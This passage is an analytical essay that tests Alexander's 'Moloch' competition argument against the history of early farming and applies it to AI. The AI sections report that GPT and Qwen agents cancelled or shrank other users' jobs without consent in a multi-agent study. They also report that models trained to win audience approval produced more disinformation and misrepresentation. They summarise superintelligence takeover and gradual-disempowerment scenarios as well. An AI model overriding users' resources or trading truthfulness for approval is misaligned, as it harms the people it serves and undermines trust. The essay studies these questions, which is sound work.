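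Bowles and Choi (2019) argue in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* that the first farmers came from rare groups of foragers who had already settled down and recognized private property. They find little support for the idea that population growth forced people to farm, and cite evidence that populations were falling at the time. If they are right, Diamond was wrong about why farming began, though not necessarily about how it later spread. On their account, imitating farmers would also have been harder than Alexander assumes, because a foraging band would have had to change its rules about sharing as well as its diet.

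### Whether people could refuse or go back

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued against the idea that farming was a trap. They stress that some 3,000 years passed in the Middle East between the first cultivation of wild cereals and the full domestication of crops. People caught in a trap, they argue, would not have taken so long. Many people seem to have farmed a little on the side without committing to it. Foragers in California knew of farming peoples but did not take up farming. In Britain, people gave up growing cereals around 3300 BC and went back to gathering hazelnuts, although they kept their cattle and pigs.

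In *Babylonian Banter*, the physicist Tom Murphy replies that Graeber and Wengrow treat societies like animals in separate cages. A social arrangement can last for centuries in isolation and still lose out once neighboring societies can reach it. Three thousand years is also short compared with the time humans had spent foraging. In Murphy's view, farming only had to take hold somewhere, because it tended to expand from there. He adds that history has few cases of farming giving way to foraging.

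Farming could have spread slowly and still won eventually, but it might not have if enough groups had returned to foraging. Suppose that every century 2% of forager groups take up farming and 1% of farming groups give it up. Farming then levels off at two-thirds of all groups. To take over almost everywhere, farming groups must either grow faster than forager groups or find it harder to quit as time passes. Both are likely, because settled life raises birth rates and a growing population soon exceeds what wild food can support.

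But the lock-in claim is too strong for early farmers. *Spread of the cycles* describes the first shift to farming as reversible. Where there are few people, wild food is plentiful and foraging yields more food for the same effort. As the population grows, each extra forager finds less, while each extra farmer can harvest about as much as the last if there is spare land, so farming becomes worthwhile above a certain density. Below that density, people can return to foraging, and some did. Britain's population seems to have been falling when its people gave up cereals, which fits this explanation.

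The land around Bury also emptied around 3000 BC, and forest grew back. Seersholm and colleagues sequenced 132 genomes from the tomb there and found no one buried after the gap who was related to anyone buried before it. More than 80% of the later group's ancestry came from a population in Iberia. When population pressure eased, more farmers arrived from the south. No one knows whether any survivors wanted to live by foraging, but they would have had farming neighbors again within a few centuries.

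In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott described a different obstacle to leaving farming, coercion by early states. He argued that these states depended on grain because cereals ripen at a predictable time, above ground, and keep well, so a tax collector can easily see, measure and take the crop. He also argued that they held on to their farmers with forced labor, slavery and walls that kept people in as well as enemies out, though many people still fled. If he is right, some farmers could have lived another way but stayed because their rulers gave them no choice. The lock-in claim includes only two obstacles, rivals and overpopulation.

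State coercion cannot explain how farming began. *Private property, not productivity, precipitated Neolithic agricultural revolution*, in Popular Archaeology, points out that people in several regions took up farming thousands of years before any government could have imposed it on armed foragers. Scott emphasized this gap himself. His argument concerns why farming lasted and became more intensive, and it weakens the claim that competition between groups was the only thing that kept people farming.

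### Misuse of the Malthusian trap

In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the historian Bret Devereaux (2025) objects to treating the Malthusian trap as a law that makes every improvement pointless. He accepts that the logic holds given Malthus's premises and unlimited time, but farming societies existed for a limited time and their populations grew slowly. New techniques, trade, plagues and invasions usually arrived before a society reached its limit, and world population never stopped growing for long enough to suggest a ceiling. Even at the limit, people can be better off in ways that do not raise the birth rate. A peasant with a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct lives better than one who eats the same amount in a mud hut.

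This is a good argument against the view that farmers had to return to bare subsistence. It is weaker for the period Diamond wrote about, because Devereaux's examples are mostly Roman and medieval, thousands of years after the first farmers. There could also have been steady growth worldwide and hunger in one valley after another, if farmers kept moving to new land. Devereaux does not dispute the competition claim. He writes that farmers displaced more thinly spread societies as they expanded, often violently.

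### Farmers against nomads

Alexander went further than Diamond when he wrote that farming civilizations were bound to outcompete nomadic ones. But in Scandinavia, according to Seersholm and colleagues, farming communities disappeared around the start of the third millennium BC, and people descended from mobile herders of the steppe, the grasslands north of the Black Sea, took their place. The newcomers may not have defeated the farmers, whose population had already declined, perhaps because of exhausted soil or disease. Some of the dead at Bury, near Paris, carried the bacteria that cause plague and relapsing fever. People of steppe ancestry arrived in that area only after about 2500 BC and mixed with the farmers they found.

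Herders also produce food, by breeding and protecting animals, and they can usually feed more people from an area of grassland than foragers can. Their success against farmers in Scandinavia is evidence against the claim that farmers beat nomads, but not against the claim that food producers beat foragers, because both sides produced food. Herding can support people on grassland too dry for crops, and mounted herders can quickly gather a large force against scattered villages. Devereaux notes that much of the Eurasian steppe and the American Great Plains remained grazing land until about 150 years ago.

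The Comanche took over the southern plains in the early 18th century, partly by driving out Apache groups who grew crops in the river valleys and whose villages were easy to find and raid. They then held off Spanish, Mexican and Texan settlers for well over a century. This is close to the opposite of what Alexander uses them to illustrate, since they lived largely on wild bison and could be called foragers who beat farmers. But their strength came from the horse, a domesticated animal that Spanish colonists had brought to the region. They bred large herds and traded horses and bison products to farming peoples for maize and other goods. Without horses they would have hunted on foot, and there is little reason to think that they could have held the plains that way.

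## Does the farming model fit competition involving AI?

Alexander argues that competitors keep giving up things they value to gain an edge, so he has to explain why people still have art, friendship and free time. He attributes this to the four restraints, which he expects technology to weaken.

### What has held competition back

One restraint on competition is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the first animals to find it live well until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks humanity is living on a similar windfall, with far more resources than its current population needs. Software can copy itself in moments, so digital workers could use up the surplus almost at once.

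Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, and a sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each. Drugs that replace sleep would weaken such limits, and machines that never tire would remove them.

Markets and elections also restrain competition, because they reward people for serving others. In Alexander's example, the owner of an Ethiopian coffee plantation is competing desperately with rivals. He can't let the coffee get too bad, or Americans will stop buying it, and he can't cut wages too far, or his workers will leave. But he treats these people well only while he needs them and they can refuse him. If a pesticide raises the yield and makes customers sick without their knowing why, he will use it. If a baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, he can lower wages. Once a robot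 picks coffee more cheaply than a person, he can dismiss the workers.

The last restraint is coordination through laws, treaties and customs that punish anyone who makes the sacrifice. Alexander considers it the only good one of the four. Technology helps people organize, but it also lets them trade in ways no government can trace. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be stronger than everyone trying to restrain it.

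Farming fits the parts about resources and physical limits fairly well. The first farmers had an early windfall, and settled life relaxed a limit on births. Farming tells us much less about the other two restraints. Foraging bands had no mass markets or elections, and no government governed all of them, so their history can't show how such protections fail.

### Two bad endings and a remedy

Alexander expects one of two endings unless people make an extraordinary effort to avoid them. In the first, feared by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, someone builds a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, and it uses up everything else to achieve it. The second builds on the economist Robin Hanson's idea of an economy of emulated minds, which are software versions of human brains that can copy and edit themselves. In Alexander's version, the minds that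 give up love and art outcompete the rest, and eventually none of the minds are conscious, though the economy still produces a great deal.

Only the emulated minds are caught in a multipolar trap. The paper-clip machine has no competitors once it has won, though competition might explain why its developers built it carelessly.

Alexander's remedy is a superintelligence that shares human values and permanently suppresses competition, including competition for its own position. He thinks this is possible because an AI that can improve itself might get so far ahead that no rival could catch up.

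The obvious objection is that this concentrates all power in one system. Its developers would have to get its values right the first time, since nobody could remove it afterward. Alexander sees the same danger in human government, where a single ruler can end destructive competition but may turn out to be someone like Stalin. Unlike a dictator, who depends on generals and officials, a superintelligence might depend on no one. The remedy could also create its own trap, because if the first developer to succeed shapes everything that follows, all of them have a reason to hurry, and the careful ones may lose.

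Hanson also uses farming as a precedent. In a 2010 post collected in *Our Past*, he wrote that farming required large changes in behavior, most of them unnatural to foragers. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) uses the foraging, farming and industrial eras to predict the next one, and suggests that emulated workers living near subsistence would hold values closer to those of farmers. Hanson does not share Alexander's horror at this future.

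*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a conclusion close to Alexander's by different reasoning. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on them, and that AI could gradually end that dependence without a sudden takeover. One precedent it gives is states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

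### A few companies and thousands of bands

The foraging bands had no common authority, and most did not know the others existed. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and each operates under a government that can inspect it, fine it or forbid what it is doing. An agreement among these companies would be far easier to reach and enforce than one among all the bands of the Near East.

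Governments have no authority above them. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that keep people in charge of defense and administration to fall behind states that hand more power to AI. The farming model therefore fits competition between countries better than competition between companies in the same country.

### Years instead of millennia

Farming spread so slowly that it was still filling up the earth when the industrial revolution began, as Devereaux points out in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*. Competition between companies can move much faster. Suppose a group with some advantage starts with 1% of a population or market, and its rivals neither grow nor shrink.

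| Growth of the advantaged group per year | Years to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 0.5%, as in the earlier farming example | About 1,840 |
| 10% | About 96 |
| 50% | About 23 |

Slow change leaves time for plagues, inventions and changes of government to interrupt the process. At 50% a year there is much less time, and laws that take a decade to pass may come too late. The first farmers could not have known what their descendants would suffer many centuries later, but faster change means that people who make decisions about AI may live to see the results. This gives them a better chance of noticing the trap and a more personal reason to avoid it.

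### The recovery after farming

Farming is a poor example of Alexander's claim that a value is "gone forever" once every competitor has sacrificed it. Height recovered in many regions, and most descendants of farmers now live longer and own far more than foragers did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), noting that foragers never quite died out and that farming "worked out in the end".

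Hundreds of generations lived and died before industry made ordinary people rich, and Alexander could fairly reply that a loss lasting ten thousand years is bad enough. But his argument about AI depends on competition destroying values permanently, which is different from a process that can reverse itself after ten thousand years.

Industrial growth may also have helped ordinary people because employers and governments still had to rely on them, a reliance that AI would remove. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

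### Doing without people

Farming changed how people lived, but people still did the work. Even a king who treated his peasants badly had to keep enough of them alive and fit to bring in the harvest. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US national income has gone to labor for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence as customers.

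Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might remain comfortable, living on investments or government payments, but lose control over where the economy is going. In the worse outcome, AI systems could outbid people for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities. Their example of prosperity without influence is Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose peoples have little power in the countries around them.

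That example suggests that people in an AI economy may have more in common with the foragers, whose neighbors had no use for them and wanted their land. Alexander compares them instead with the tribes that took up farming and suffered for it. If the forager comparison is better, the later recovery of farmers' descendants offers little comfort, because foragers who were killed or driven into deserts did not share in it.

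No state or economy has yet managed without people, so the argument rests on partial cases. Oil states, for example, still need workers and soldiers. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, which suggests that good institutions can last even when a state loses some of the need for people that produced them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is reasonable because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and stable trade, which a society in serious decline might not keep running.

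### Losing a value and ceasing to hold it

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that how people get their energy shapes what they think is right. Foragers tend to prize equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers accept more hierarchy and less violence, and people in societies that run on fossil fuels object to both. He thinks farmers came to approve of hierarchy because their societies needed it to function.

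If so, farming changed people as well as their circumstances. A man who hates his lord but obeys him has lost something he values, while his great-grandson, who thinks lords are part of the natural order, doesn't value it. Under Alexander's rule, everyone ends up worse off. That is true of the first man, but it is harder to say of his great-grandson, at least by the great-grandson's own standards.

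The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, replying to Morris in the same book, distinguished what a society values from what is worth valuing. With that distinction, one can say that the great-grandson is worse off without realizing it. Anyone who rejects it has to explain why the foragers' standards should count for more than his.

AI could bring about either change. People might resent handing decisions to machines but do it anyway to keep up, or they might grow up thinking it strange that humans ever made such decisions. Morris's account does not cover the possibility that AI replaces people altogether, because it concerns people who adapt to a new way of life.

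### Whether competition is really that harsh

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Alexander describes perfect competition, which hardly exists. In *Perfect Competition*, the next post in the series, he lists what it requires, including many sellers of identical goods, free entry, complete information and no transport costs. Under those conditions nobody has anything to spare, and anyone who spends effort on anything but competing fails. Real competitors usually have some slack. A society that used up all its slack would also stop raising children and maintaining its roads, and it would collapse at the next shock.

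Alexander later moved some way toward this view. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), he argued that evolution works best somewhere between total competition and none, because an organ such as an eye may need time to develop before it gives an advantage.

Even if there are only a few AI developers, they may not have slack. Mowshowitz describes some markets as harsher than perfect competition because companies in them accept losses now in the hope of dominating later. His examples are ride-hailing and, at times, airlines. AI developers that spend heavily to gain a decisive lead would be in a similar position.

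The blogger José Luis Ricón argued that Alexander's traps depend on people being completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would be enough to change the outcome. It would not be enough in one of Alexander's own examples, in which a thousand fish farms share a lake and each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month and would save a completely selfish owner only $1. An owner who valued each neighbor's dollar at five cents would value the filter at about $51. He would install one only if he valued each neighbor's dollar at about 30 cents or more.

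Slight altruism therefore doesn't solve the problem directly. Ricón's better solution is a contract that takes effect only if every owner signs, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. Each owner then earns $700 a month instead of nothing. A little goodwill makes it easier to propose such a contract and to shame a holdout, but the contract still needs a court to enforce it. Fish farmers and AI companies have courts, but the foraging bands had none, and no court has reliable power over rival states.

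Neither writer extends his optimism to the most advanced AI. Mowshowitz says the usual defenses would fail against an AI with human-level generality or better, and concedes that the danger grows in a technologically advanced world where shocks no longer occur. Ricón leaves superintelligence and emulated minds as unsolved problems. Their replies weaken Alexander's account of ordinary life much more than his forecast.

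### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, which takes its title from Alexander's essay, tested whether training a language model to please an audience also makes it less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, biographies and news articles. Another model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between the messages. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning messages, and in one version also on the audience's comments. Afterward, a model checked the output for false claims and other harmful content.

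The table gives the percentage of messages that the checker flagged before and after training with comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
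| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, amounts to about three more false posts per hundred.

Two results fit badly with Alexander's rule, in which competitors give up a value to gain an advantage. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won only 50.5% of comparisons with those of the untrained model (50% would be a tie), so the dishonesty brought almost no advantage. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but disinformation in elections did not change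 on average.

The trained Llama model was also more persuasive to real people, who preferred its sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But nobody in the experiment could catch a seller lying and refuse to buy from it again, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication. No honest seller went out of business, either. The experiment shows that rewarding popularity can make a model less truthful, which is one step in Alexander's process, but it doesn't test whether truthful competitors disappear.

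OpenAI also restricts training on election content, and its system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of the company's models on it. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

### Agents that share resources

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied what happens when AI agents working for different people need the same thing. It compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator serving everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings: a shared computing budget, a fully booked clinic, a queue for merging software changes, and group orders or bookings.

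The coordinators generally did better. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator. This appears to support Alexander's claim that someone who sees the whole situation could avoid outcomes that separate competitors cannot.

But most of the failures had little to do with ruthless competition. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent placing the order often did so before reading the message about one user's special request. Some agents did behave more like Alexander's competitors. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher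 for the group as a whole, so the interference did not simply leave everyone worse off.

Simple rules often worked as well as a single coordinator. At the clinic, telling every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what it heard raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% under a coordinator. This is some evidence against the idea that only an all-powerful gardener can prevent bad outcomes. But the researchers could impose the rules, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared systems that arise on their own may have nobody who can. The study also tested only coordination, not selection, because agents that grabbed more did not multiply or replace the others.

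### A company that decided not to stop alone

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Critics saw the decision as giving in to competitive pressure. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the decision.

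Anthropic's reasoning resembles the lock-in claim but is not quite the same. Alexander's tribes had to farm or be destroyed. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would do no good, which could be true even if the company would survive a pause. A company that wanted to keep growing could give the same explanation, so Anthropic's decision is weak evidence of how much choice it had. Since Anthropic did not pause, nobody found out whether its rivals would have overtaken it or followed its example.

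Mowshowitz argues that the expectation of ruthless competition often does more damage than the competition itself. If each developer keeps going because it expects the others to, none will stop, even if all of them would have stopped with some assurance about the rest. A developer could promise to pause if named rivals also pause, with outside inspectors to check, which would work much like the fish farmers' contract. The developer would lose little if its rivals refused, and their answers would show how many of them really wanted to stop.
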